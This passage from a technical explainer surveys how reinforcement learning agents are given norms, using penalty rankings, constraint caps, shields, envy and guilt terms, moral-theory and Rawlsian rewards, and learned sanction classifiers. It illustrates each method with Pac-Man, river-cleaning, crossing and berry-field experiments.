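When the deadline ranked above the ban on dangerous areas, the penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The deadline has the smaller penalty despite its higher rank, presumably because the income from the market already gives the merchant a reason to go there. With only the ban, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided the second dangerous area.

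Neufeld and colleagues proved that an agent that learns the best policy under these penalties breaks its norms as little as the ranking allows, when later violations count for less. A designer can also suspend a norm and bring it back without repeating the computationally intensive part of the calculation. In one run, a permission to cut wood took effect only after 15 steps, and the merchant passed the first tree and cut the second. But the calculation scales badly. It took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory for the two norms in the sunset example.

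Under a strict ranking, any added risk of breaking the highest norm also outweighs any reward for the task, and more computing power wouldn't fix this. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, July 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none. With an ordinary penalty, the reward for a trip can outweigh a small risk. If a trip is worth 10 and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the car drives as long as the penalty for a collision is below 10 million.

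Their alternative is to search for penalties by trial and judge the resulting behaviour with a softer ranking. Each candidate policy gets the score

ζ = G/G_max + b^w₁·c₁ + b^w₂·c₂ + …

where G/G_max is the agent's ordinary reward as a share of the maximum, c_i is 1 if the agent never breaks norm i and falls toward 0 as violations approach the maximum possible, and w_i is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms may share a rank. Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10, so a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and a norm of rank 1 has a weight of 10. A policy may then lose one percentage point of compliance with the upper norm if it gains more than ten points on the lower one. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking.

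With this score, the car leaves the garage because a completed trip that earns the maximum reward adds 1, while a one-in-a-million risk of collision subtracts only 0.00001. But the car would also drive at a 5 per cent risk of collision, since that subtracts only 0.5. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the choice of b can make that decision look purely technical.

The search uses an optimization program that proposes a set of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trains five agents with them, lets each play 1,000 games and computes ζ. The program uses the results to choose the next set, and tries 100 sets in all. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with training runs of that length needs about 2,500 core-hours. In the merchant's world, the search found different penalties from the exact method, but they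 led to the same behaviour.

### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in a small Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Pac-Man gets 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. After it eats a power pellet, it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, while a "vegetarian" version permits eating the blue one. The "hungry" norm conflicts with the vegan norm because it requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. A final norm requires Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost.

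The agents were trained with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps. Each row below is an average over 20 separately trained agents that played 10,000 games each.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | "Hungry" violations per game | Games won | Score |
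|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.0089 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.0048 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and standing still | DQN | 0.86 | 0.12 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and standing still | PPO | 1.10 | 0.03 | 90% | 1,030 |

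Under the vegan norm alone, both algorithms almost stopped eating ghosts. The score fell by more than 40 per cent because obeying the norm meant giving up about 740 points for 3.7 ghosts. DQN lost only 621 points because it also won more games. Two other methods, which plan with an abstract model of the maze, averaged 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts eaten per game and scored slightly less. Under the vegetarian norms, the methods had similar numbers of violations.

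The two algorithms also differed in how well they used the permission. DQN ate 1.9 blue ghosts per game, as many as it did without norms, while PPO ate only 0.7. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had more trouble telling the ghosts apart.

When the hungry and vegan norms conflicted, PPO learned to compromise by eating about one ghost per game, and it still won 82 per cent of its games. DQN won 18 per cent. It obeyed the hungry norm in 59 per cent of games but ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent, so in about half of all games it must have complied only because it failed to reach 100 points.

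The comparison favours PPO somewhat, because Neufeld and colleagues had tuned the penalties for this pair of norms with PPO. But DQN had also done worse in earlier trials with hand-set penalties. Oddly, DQN recovered when they added the norm about standing still, which came with its own penalties. An agent's behaviour under conflicting norms therefore depends on its training as well as on the written norms, so a designer has to test the trained agent rather than rely on the formulas.

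When the hungry norm ranked above the vegetarian norm, raising b led to slightly fewer violations of the hungry norm but many more of the vegetarian norm.

All these agents received a list of 83 facts about the game, such as where the ghosts were. Neufeld and colleagues also trained a DQN agent on images of the screen instead of this list, along with the automaton's state. This agent learned the vegan norm just as well, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game, but training failed for the conflicting norms. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes only when the score reaches 100, and the agent had trouble connecting it to the ghosts it had passed up, especially when eating a ghost also brought a penalty.

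### Who writes the norm and labels the world

In all these experiments, someone had to write each norm as a formula, which becomes harder when the rules refer to one another. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes a traffic code that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits turning right if it is safe. A program needs further rules saying that turning right counts as proceeding and that passing within a metre of something counts as unsafe. Neufeld used a theorem prover for this reasoning, which decides at each step whether the agent has broken a norm. The prover handles interlocking rules better than separate formulas do, but it requires heavy computation at every training step.

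In Alcaraz's method, several advisers, each representing a party such as a taxi company or the police, argue over whether a norm applies. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) deals with norms that people change while the agent is running, such as a patient's wishes about who may see their health records. Its method resolves conflicts between the norms by formal reasoning and uses the result to restrict the agent's plans. Other designers cap the rate of violations or filter out forbidden actions, and some have agents learn the logical rules from examples.

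Alcaraz also objects to subtracting violations from the reward at all, because an agent that can earn unlimited reward may always gain more from a violation than it loses. The objection matters little in Pac-Man, where the highest possible score is 1,795, but it does matter where nobody knows how much an agent could gain.

All these methods depend on correct labels. A game program can record exactly when Pac-Man eats a ghost, but a robot must infer events from camera images. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of labelling errors on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The middle cell is off limits unless a sign turns green. The arm plans its moves instead of learning them from reward, but its rules need labels in the same way. It followed its rules in 93 per cent of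 runs when it had the cube's true position, and in 64.7 per cent when it estimated the position from images. Adding a safety margin of 4 centimetres around the cube raised the lower figure to 88.7 per cent.

Labelling errors also caused false reports of violations. Another rule required the arm to move the cube out of the middle cell if it got in, but in 68 of the 129 cases where that rule took effect, the cube wasn't in the cell. In a restraining bolt, such errors would punish an agent for obeying and so weaken its incentive to obey. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) offers a partial remedy with a method that learns an automaton from unreliable labels. Agents trained with this method did about as well as agents trained with hand-written automata.

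Even with perfect labels, a rule as plain as "keep out of the middle cell" has several readings, so a compliance figure means little unless the exact test is given. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under different readings. The arm complied in 65.5 per cent of runs under the test that no part of the cube was allowed to touch the cell at any point, and in 97.8 per cent under the test that counted only where the cube's centre came to rest.

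These experiments also train one agent in a world where nobody else learns. The ghosts in Pac-Man wander at random, so a penalty that deters the agent will keep deterring it. In the river game, the other agents learn too, and the penalty an agent needs can change with their behavior. In the earlier example with five agents, an agent gains 2 by idling when three others clean, and loses 4 by idling when exactly two do. A designer who searched for a penalty while two others were cleaning would find that the agent needs none, but the agent would stop cleaning as soon as a third joined in.

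## Does building norms into every agent's reward make a group cooperate?

A designer who controls the whole group does not have to tune a penalty to one particular set of partners. The designer can give every agent the same violation cost and make it large. Agent i then learns from

r′_i(t) = r_i(t) − c·v_i(t)

where r_i(t) is its ordinary reward at step t, v_i(t) is 1 if it breaks the norm at that step and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the violation cost. In the river example with five agents, cleaning costs an agent 2, and everyone gets 6 if at least three clean. Suppose the norm tells every agent to clean. If c is above 2, an agent does better by cleaning whatever the others do, so the cost removes the start-up problem and the free-rider problem together. Cooperation also survives continued learning, because no change in the others' behaviour can make idling pay.

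Under this norm, all five agents clean when three would be enough, so each gets 4 instead of the average of 4.8 they would get under a rota. The norm also relies on every agent having the violation cost. The next table shows the equilibria when only some agents have it. The payoffs count the harvest and the work but not the violation cost.

| Agents with the cost | Other agents that clean | Reward of agents with the cost | Reward of the others |
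|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | Two | 4 | 4 if they clean, 6 if they idle |
| 2 | One | 4 | 4 if it cleans, 6 if they idle |
| 3 or 4 | None | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | – | 4 | – |

A lone agent with the norm built into its reward may keep cleaning a river that stays filthy. Two such agents are enough to start the harvest, because a third agent then gains by joining them. With three or four, the harvest is safe, but the agents that follow the norm earn less than those that ignore it.

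The penalty for breaking the norm must also suit the environment. If cleaning came to reduce an agent's reward by 3, a penalty of 2.5 would no longer deter idling.

### A cap on violations

Instead of setting the price of a violation, a designer can decide how many violations are acceptable and let the training program find the price. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, describe such problems as constrained Markov games. Agents in these games incur costs as well as rewards, for instance a cost of 1 per violation, and the problem is to

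maximise J(π) subject to C_i(π) ≤ d_i for every agent i

Here π stands for all the agents' policies together, J is their expected discounted reward, C_i is agent i's expected discounted cost, and d_i is the cap on that cost.

A common way to solve the problem is to turn the cap into a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises J − λ(C − d), and after each round of training the program changes the price to

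λ_new = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the cap is 2 violations per episode, the agent currently commits 5, λ is 1 and η is 0.1. The new price is 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 1.3. If the agent then cuts its violations to 1 per episode, the price falls to 1.2.

This solves the problem of a changing penalty, at least while training continues. In the river example, an agent gains 2 by idling because three others clean. If the cap is one idle day in ten, η is 0.5 and λ is updated after every day, then λ rises by 0.45 each day the agent idles. On the fifth day it passes 2, so the agent starts to clean. λ then drops by 0.05 a day until it is below 2, when the agent idles again. In the long run the agent idles one day in ten, the most the cap allows. If the gain from idling rose to 3, λ would climb past 3 without anyone adjusting it. With a cap of zero, λ could only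 rise, so the agent would eventually stop idling for good. But once the designer ends training and freezes λ, it is an ordinary fixed penalty for violations again.

Gu and colleagues built two algorithms for groups: MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses multipliers, and MACPO. In MACPO, the agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each makes the best small change that it estimates will stay within the cap. For an idealised version of MACPO, they proved that the group's reward never falls between rounds and that the agents always stay within every cap. The version with neural networks only approximates this and sometimes has to recover from a policy that exceeds a cap.

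In tests on simulated robots, different agents controlled different parts of each robot's body, and the robot had to avoid hitting certain areas. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both reduced violations to about zero. Violations fell more steadily with MACPO, while MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. Neither earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, an algorithm that ignored the constraints.

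All the agents in a robot share one reward, however, so none can gain at the others' expense. The experiments are good evidence that a group can learn to stay within caps, but they don't include a social dilemma. Ding (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a multiplier method learns efficiently when two agents have directly opposed rewards. In the river example, the agents' rewards are neither fully shared nor directly opposed.

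A group can also have a single cap on its total violations, but this makes it hard to tell which agents caused them. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the total among agents and time steps, and uses these shares to train the agents' policies. The multiplier still depends on the group's total.

### Filtering out forbidden actions

A shield is a program that checks the combination of actions the agents propose against a rule and replaces forbidden actions before they reach the environment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) adds a principle of minimal interference, which says the shield should intervene as rarely as possible and change the actions of as few agents as it can.

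In the river example, a shield could enforce the rule that at least three agents clean. If two propose to clean, it sends one of the other three to join them. The group then averages 4.8, more than under the fixed cost. But agents would learn not to volunteer, because one that proposes to clean always gets 4, while one that proposes to idle might be left in the orchard and get 6. If nobody volunteers and the shield picks three cleaners at random, each agent still averages 4.8. The group cooperates perfectly while the shield is on, but if someone turned it off, nobody would clean and the harvest would stop.

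A central shield has to account for every combination of the agents' actions, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the group. The 2021 paper also divides the work among several smaller shields. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent a shield with a simple rule and prove that these rules together guarantee the rule for the group. In their case studies, this cut computation time from hours to seconds.

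Shields can also discourage actions without ruling them out. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a shield that changes its probability of taking action a in state s from π(a|s) to

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s)·P(safe|s,a) / P(safe|s)

where P(safe|s,a) is the probability that the action complies with the rule, and P(safe|s) is the average of this probability over the agent's original policy. Suppose an agent idles 80 per cent of the time and cleans 20 per cent, and the shield rates idling as 10 per cent safe and cleaning as fully safe. The average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The agent now idles 0.08/0.28, or 29 per cent of the time. Rating idling as 0 per cent safe would rule it out.

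Chatterji and Acar trained pairs of agents in three games. In the stag hunt, the shield forbade the safe option of hunting hare. In the centipede game, two agents take turns choosing whether to continue or to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot, and the shield discouraged stopping early. The third game was a stag hunt on a grid, where the agents had to find the stag and could harvest plants instead. These are the average rewards after training with PPO.

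| Game | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, per step | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Centipede, per episode | 42.8 | 100.5 |
| Stag hunt on a grid, weak shield, per episode | 16.1 | 79.8 |
| Stag hunt on a grid, strong shield, per episode | 16.1 | 393.1 |

The first result is unsurprising, because the shield forced the agents to hunt stag. The grid is a better test, since the agents still had to learn how to hunt together. The weak shield required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, while the strong one required it everywhere.

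These games also suit shields. Cooperation in a stag hunt sustains itself once established, so a shield that gets it started might later be removed. Removing the shield would not work in the public goods game that Chatterji and Acar gave to groups of five. Each agent keeps a coin or contributes it, and the game multiplies the contributions by a factor and divides the result equally among the group. When the factor is 2.5, a contributed coin returns half a coin to its owner. If shields force four agents to contribute, the fifth gets 3 coins by keeping its own and 2.5 by contributing. If it keeps its coin, the other four get 2 each.

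When Chatterji and Acar varied the number of shielded agents, cooperation rose with each one they added, partly because shielded agents always contributed. Unshielded agents also cooperated more when they shared a neural network with shielded ones, even where this lowered their own reward. This happened because the same training updates changed both kinds of agent, and an agent trained separately by someone else would not receive those updates. Because the shield was fixed, shielded agents kept contributing even when the average factor was 0.5 and contributing destroyed wealth, so the group earned less.

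### Envy and guilt

The methods so far require someone to say which actions are forbidden. Another approach gives agents a concern for how rewards are distributed and lets them work out what to do about it. Hughes and colleagues took a model of human fairness from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt and adapted it to Markov games. Each of N agents learns from

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

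where both sums run over the other agents j. The first sum grows when others earn more than agent i, and α sets the strength of this envy. The second grows when agent i earns more than others, and β sets the strength of its guilt. Agents rarely eat apples at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals that fade with time:

e_i(t) = γ·k·e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

where γ is the discount factor and k controls how fast old rewards fade.

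Guilt deters free-riding more strongly when more agents cooperate. In the river example, an idler with four cleaners around it has 2 more than each of them. Its guilt is β/4 × 8 = 2β, which is more than the 2 it saves by not cleaning if β is above 1. With three cleaners and another idler, its guilt is only 1.5β, so β has to be above 1.33. In the actual game, the agent is penalized for a gap in rewards at every step until the gap closes, and the best values Hughes and colleagues found were 0.05 for β and 5 for α.

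Groups of five agents were trained in Cleanup and Harvest, where an agent could also give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. In Cleanup, when guilt was built into all five agents' rewards, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than agents rewarded only for collecting apples. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because a fine may drive an agent from the orchard but doesn't teach it to clean.

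In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, while envy worked even when just one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined those that overharvested, and they learned to hold back, but the fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

Envy and guilt worked partly by giving agents early feedback. Overharvesting an orchard lowers agents' rewards much later, when the orchard is depleted, whereas envy and guilt change those rewards as soon as one agent pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal, its benefit in Cleanup disappeared.

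When some agents lack the term, the outcome depends on which motive the others have. One envious agent can protect an orchard, but guilty agents have to make up most of the group, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as "quite exploitable". Neither motive transfers well between the two worlds, so a designer has to know which kind of dilemma the agents will face. The agents also have to see one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) is an attempt to do without this information.

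### Moral theories as rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turned several moral theories into rewards and trained pairs of agents in repeated dilemmas. Some rewards depend on an action's consequences, and others on whether the action follows a norm.

The difference matters when a moral agent meets a selfish one. A utilitarian agent adds its partner's payoff to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the two payoffs total 6 if both agents cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The utilitarian therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can defect every time and get 4 while the utilitarian gets 0.

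A norm-based agent might instead lose ξ whenever it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) writes this kind of reward as R_env + α·R_action, the payoff from the game plus a weighted judgement of the action. If the weighted penalty is above 1, the agent has no reason to defect against a steady cooperator. It can still defend itself against a steady defector by defecting. But if both partners start by defecting, neither breaks the norm by continuing, so the penalty doesn't move them toward cooperation.

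*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that, in populations of moral and selfish learners, some types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. This is more encouraging than the result in which a utilitarian agent was exploited. There is less evidence about what happens when the environment changes. Tennant and colleagues later trained a language model with moral rewards, and it applied what it had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too alike to show that the model had learned anything general.

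### Helping whoever is worst off

Agents that learn from a group's existing customs can pass on any unfairness in them. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) therefore starts from the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to those who have least. In its experiments, an agent receives an extra reward of 0.4 when it improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't.

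Woodgate and colleagues compared a group of Rawlsian agents with a group of ordinary learners over 2,000 episodes in a simulated community garden, where four agents gather berries. Each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots yield more than others. Agents need berries to stay healthy and can throw them to one another. The researchers measured well-being as roughly how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carried.

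| Measure | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 means equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Total well-being | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Berries eaten by the group | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

The difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant, so the clearest gain was in how the agents shared what they had. The Rawlsian agents also developed norms, which Woodgate and colleagues defined as behaviours adopted by at least 90 per cent of the group. One norm was to throw a berry when the agent was in good health, had some berries and had a neighbour who was doing badly.

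Agents in both groups received a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry, so the ordinary agents were not purely selfish. The experiment therefore measures what the Rawlsian term adds to an existing reward for generosity. The results were similar but weaker in a second world, where tall agents could reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In each group, however, either all four agents had the Rawlsian term or none did. In a mixed group, an agent without the term would still receive berries whenever it was worst off, but would have less reason to throw any.

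Following a single ethical principle can also lead an agent to odd choices or leave it with no guidance. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) combines several in one agent.

### A pedestrian and a vehicle at a crossing

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived their reward terms from how people behave. They had 96 volunteers play 3,456 rounds of a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player controls only its speed. Players start with 50 points and lose points when they speed up or slow down, and whoever crosses first gets another 50. A collision leaves the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

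Yang and colleagues compared good rounds with bad ones and identified three features of successful coordination. The outcome became predictable early, the players' values were complementary, with one claiming priority and the other yielding, and the players recognized who had the advantage, such as a higher speed or a shorter distance to the crossing.

A neural network estimated the chances that the pedestrian would cross first, that the vehicle would, or that the two would collide. The measure of predictability was the entropy of these three probabilities, which is 1.58 bits when all are equal and about 0.57 when one is 90 per cent and the others are 5 per cent each. For values, an angle was calculated for each player from its movements, where 0° means complete selfishness and 90° complete altruism. The two angles add up to about 90° when one player goes and the other yields.

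Most of the study concerns language models that received these principles in their instructions, but Yang and colleagues also trained two reinforcement learning agents with PPO. One learned from the task alone. Its reward covered its progress, its expected and final scores, the cost of changing speed and the risk of a collision. The other agent's reward had three more terms:

0.010·ΔW/100 − 0.010·max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020·|S − 90|/90

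E is the entropy added up over the round so far, S is the sum of the two angles, and ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score.

Yang and colleagues say that these terms cover all three principles, but none of the terms refers to who has the advantage. In their formulas, the two scores add up to 150 whoever crosses first, and to −250 after a collision. If the probability of a collision is p, the combined score is W = 150 − 400p, so the ΔW term only rewards a reduction in collision risk. The agent could still learn about advantages from the positions and speeds it observed.

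By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.15 for the task-only agent and 0.05 for the agent with the norm terms. The task-only agent's angle and its opponent's summed to about 75°. With the norm terms, the sum was about 90°, close to what the reward was designed to produce. The collision probabilities are not a clean comparison, because the agent with the norm terms also had twice the weight on collision risk (0.030 instead of 0.015) and a lower weight on its own progress. Those changes may account for some of the improvement.

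Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence in a tournament of ten policies, including some that imitated people and some based on language models. Each pair played 1,000 games in each role, with starting positions and speeds that varied more widely than in the human experiment. The agent with the norm terms had the highest score, and its games also had the highest combined score. The task-only agent scored fairly well but left its partners with lower scores. When it drove the vehicle against an aggressive pedestrian, both scored close to zero.

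The norm terms helped even when the partner had none, and under a modest change in starting conditions. They also raised the agent's own score, so the task-only agent had a selfish reason to behave the same way but failed to learn to. The river is very different, because a free rider there earns more than a cleaner. It is unclear whether the benefit would last if the agents kept learning, because each trained against opponents whose policies were frozen. A pedestrian that kept learning might discover that the vehicle yields when the pedestrian pushes ahead.

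### Who controls the rewards

The main objection to all these methods is that one designer rarely controls every agent. If the five agents at the river belonged to different owners, building the norm into the reward would pass the temptation to free-ride from the agents to their owners. With the penalty for violations installed in every agent, each earns 4, but an owner who removes it earns 6. Owners would also have no easy way to check what the others had installed.

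The objection is weaker when one organization deploys the whole group, such as a warehouse operator with its own fleet of robots. The operator could pool the robots' rewards, but a penalty for violations or a guilt term gives each robot clearer feedback on its own conduct. The operator can also use a shield and make sure it stays on.

Regulation can do something similar for agents with different owners. An authority that approves vehicles for the road could require every manufacturer to meet the same limit on violations. It could test how each vehicle behaves without seeing the company's reward function. But it would have to repeat the tests for vehicles that keep learning after approval, and pedestrians would still have no norm terms. The lack of norm terms matters less for norms that benefit the agent following them, like those at the crossing, than for norms like cleaning the river.

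## Can agents learn a norm from one another's punishments?

When agents belong to different owners, nobody can install the same norm in all of them, but each agent can see what the others punish. Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier that learns a norm from this evidence alone. Each agent also earns a small internal reward for punishing what its classifier predicts the group would punish.

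### A public record of punishments

The setting is a Markov game in which all agents know which events count as punishments. In the two test worlds, that event is a hit from a short-range beam. Whenever agent j comes within range of agent i's beam, agent i has a sanctioning opportunity. Firing counts as disapproval of j, and not firing counts as approval. After each step, every agent receives a list of all the opportunities that arose anywhere in the world, with one entry for each:

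(i, j, c, z)

Here c is the context in which agent i decided whether to fire, and z is 1 if it fired and 0 if it didn't. Vinitsky and colleagues call this setup a Markov game with public sanctions.

Suppose a free rider, agent 2, passes agents 1 and 4 in the orchard. Agent 1 fires at it and agent 4 doesn't. The list then contains (1, 2, c, 1) and (4, 2, c′, 0), and agent 5 learns about both even though it is out of sight, cleaning the river. In a village, gossip would spread this information, and self-driving cars could share it through a common database.

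In principle, the context can include everything agent i has seen and done so far, but in the experiments it is only the last image agent i saw before deciding. One image is enough because an agent's colour shows what it has been doing. An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and it turns grey after eating for a while.

Counting silence as approval is a crude simplification. An agent that fails to punish a free rider because it is busy picking apples is recorded as approving of free-riding.

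### How the classifier learns

The method is called the Classifier Norm Model (CNM). It gives each agent two separate neural networks, a policy and a classifier. The classifier takes a context c and returns Ψ(c), its estimate of the probability that the group would punish in that context. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss

L = −(1/M) · Σ [z·log Ψ(c) + (1 − z)·log(1 − Ψ(c))]

where the sum runs over the M entries in the record. An entry adds little to the loss if the classifier gave a high probability to what the agent actually did. If the agent fired and the classifier had put the probability at 0.8, the entry adds 0.22. If the classifier had put it at 0.2, the entry adds 1.61.

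Training gives punishments more weight than the formula does, since the formula counts all entries equally. From each batch of experience, Vinitsky and colleagues drew 32 punishments and 1,024 cases where an agent did not punish, and gave the two sets equal total weight. As a result, Ψ(c) rises above 0.5 whenever the group punishes more often in context c than it does on average, however rare punishment is. Suppose agents meet grey and red agents equally often and punish 3 per cent of the grey ones and 1 per cent of the red ones. The best estimate is then about 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for red.

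### A reward for punishing with the group

The agent's policy learns from its ordinary reward plus a term Ω, which depends on whether it fires and on its own classifier's prediction.

| What the agent does | Ω if Ψ(c) ≥ 0.5 | Ω if Ψ(c) < 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at another agent | +α | −β |
| Holds its fire | 0 | 0 |

The agent gains α for punishing what it expects the group to punish and loses β for punishing anything else. It loses nothing if it doesn't punish. The policy also receives the classifier's yes-or-no prediction as an input, so it doesn't have to learn the norm again.

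In the example with grey and red agents, agents now gain by firing at grey and lose by firing at red. Grey agents therefore take more hits, the gap in the record widens, and the classifiers become more confident. A difference of two percentage points, which could have arisen by chance while the agents were still acting at random, becomes a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

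Agents learn from the ordinary reward to avoid whatever makes others fire at them. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps. If the agent is hit again before the mark fades, it loses 10 points of reward and disappears from the world for 25 steps.

### Berries and pollution

The first test world, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and 384 sites where berries grow. The berries are red, green or blue, and agents can replant a site in another colour. Half the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. The more sites share a colour, the faster each of them ripens, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. The next table shows the reward agents would get if they all ate equal shares of whatever ripened. The figures assume that an even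 mix produces one berry per agent, and they leave out any reward lost through punishment.

| Field | Berries per agent | Reward if the agent prefers red | Reward if the agent prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Agreeing on a colour is a start-up problem, and the agents' different tastes make it harder. Planting also earns no reward, so each agent would rather eat while others plant. The second world is the version of Clean Up described earlier, where agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean.

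Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in Clean Up, and compared them with groups of ordinary learners that could also fire the beam. The reward for a correct punishment, α, was 0.2 in Allelopathic Harvest, a fifth of the value of an ordinary berry, and 1 in Clean Up, the value of an apple. β was 0.4 in Allelopathic Harvest and 2 in Clean Up.

With CNM, the most common berry came to fill more than half the field on average, compared with a third in an even mix. In Clean Up, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. The group's total return rose in both worlds. This total subtracts the penalties agents suffered when others hit them and leaves out the internal reward Ω, so agents can't have raised it just by collecting Ω. The paper shows learning curves but gives no figure for the average gain, and groups trained the same way differed widely.

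CNM changed which agents the beam hit. The groups' gains didn't come from less fighting, since the number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up. Ordinary learners also fire the beam, to drive rivals away from food, as they did in Commons Harvest. With CNM, free riders and agents planting the second most common colour became more likely to be hit than agents planting the dominant colour, which deters free-riding and keeps the group on one colour. Breaking the norm was therefore riskier than following it, but only the lone-deviator test would show whether an agent could still gain by breaking it.

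The ability to punish is not enough without a shared standard. *Altared Environments* describes a similar berry game in which agents could fire at one another without penalty to themselves. They failed to settle on a colour unless the environment supplied a rule and rewarded them for enforcing it. When it did both, over 95 per cent of the field became one colour.

### Why some groups settle on blue

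No agent prefers blue berries, yet several groups ended up with mostly blue fields. The classifier has no information about which berries agents prefer. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and mainly punish free riders, the record shows blue planters as approved, and the bandwagon effect then pushes the group further toward blue.

In the table, every agent does better with a blue field than with an even mix. But a change from blue to red would double the reward of eight agents without reducing the reward of the other eight. The group can't make this change gradually, because a single red site in a blue field ripens at 1/383 of the speed of the blue ones. An agent therefore gains almost nothing by planting red and also risks being hit. Even if half the field were red, the total harvest would be only half that of the blue field. Vinitsky and colleagues saw a little drift in the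 blue groups late in training, perhaps because no agent prefers that colour. They still regard such arbitrary outcomes as a realistic feature of the model, since human societies also keep norms that serve them badly.

A designer could instead select among norms by their results. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) represents a group's norm as a table that sets how much an agent in one role rewards or punishes an agent in another. A program changes the table at random, lets the group learn its roles under the new version, and keeps the change if the average payoff, minus a penalty for each rule in the table, goes up. The resulting norms rewarded agents for taking on necessary but otherwise unrewarding roles, and the groups received higher payoffs than groups of self-interested or altruistic learners.

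In the berry field, such a search could jump from blue to red without passing through the mixed fields in between. But someone has to run the trials and compare the group's payoffs. CNM is meant for cases where agents keep their rewards private, so nobody could make that comparison.

### When the classifier keeps learning

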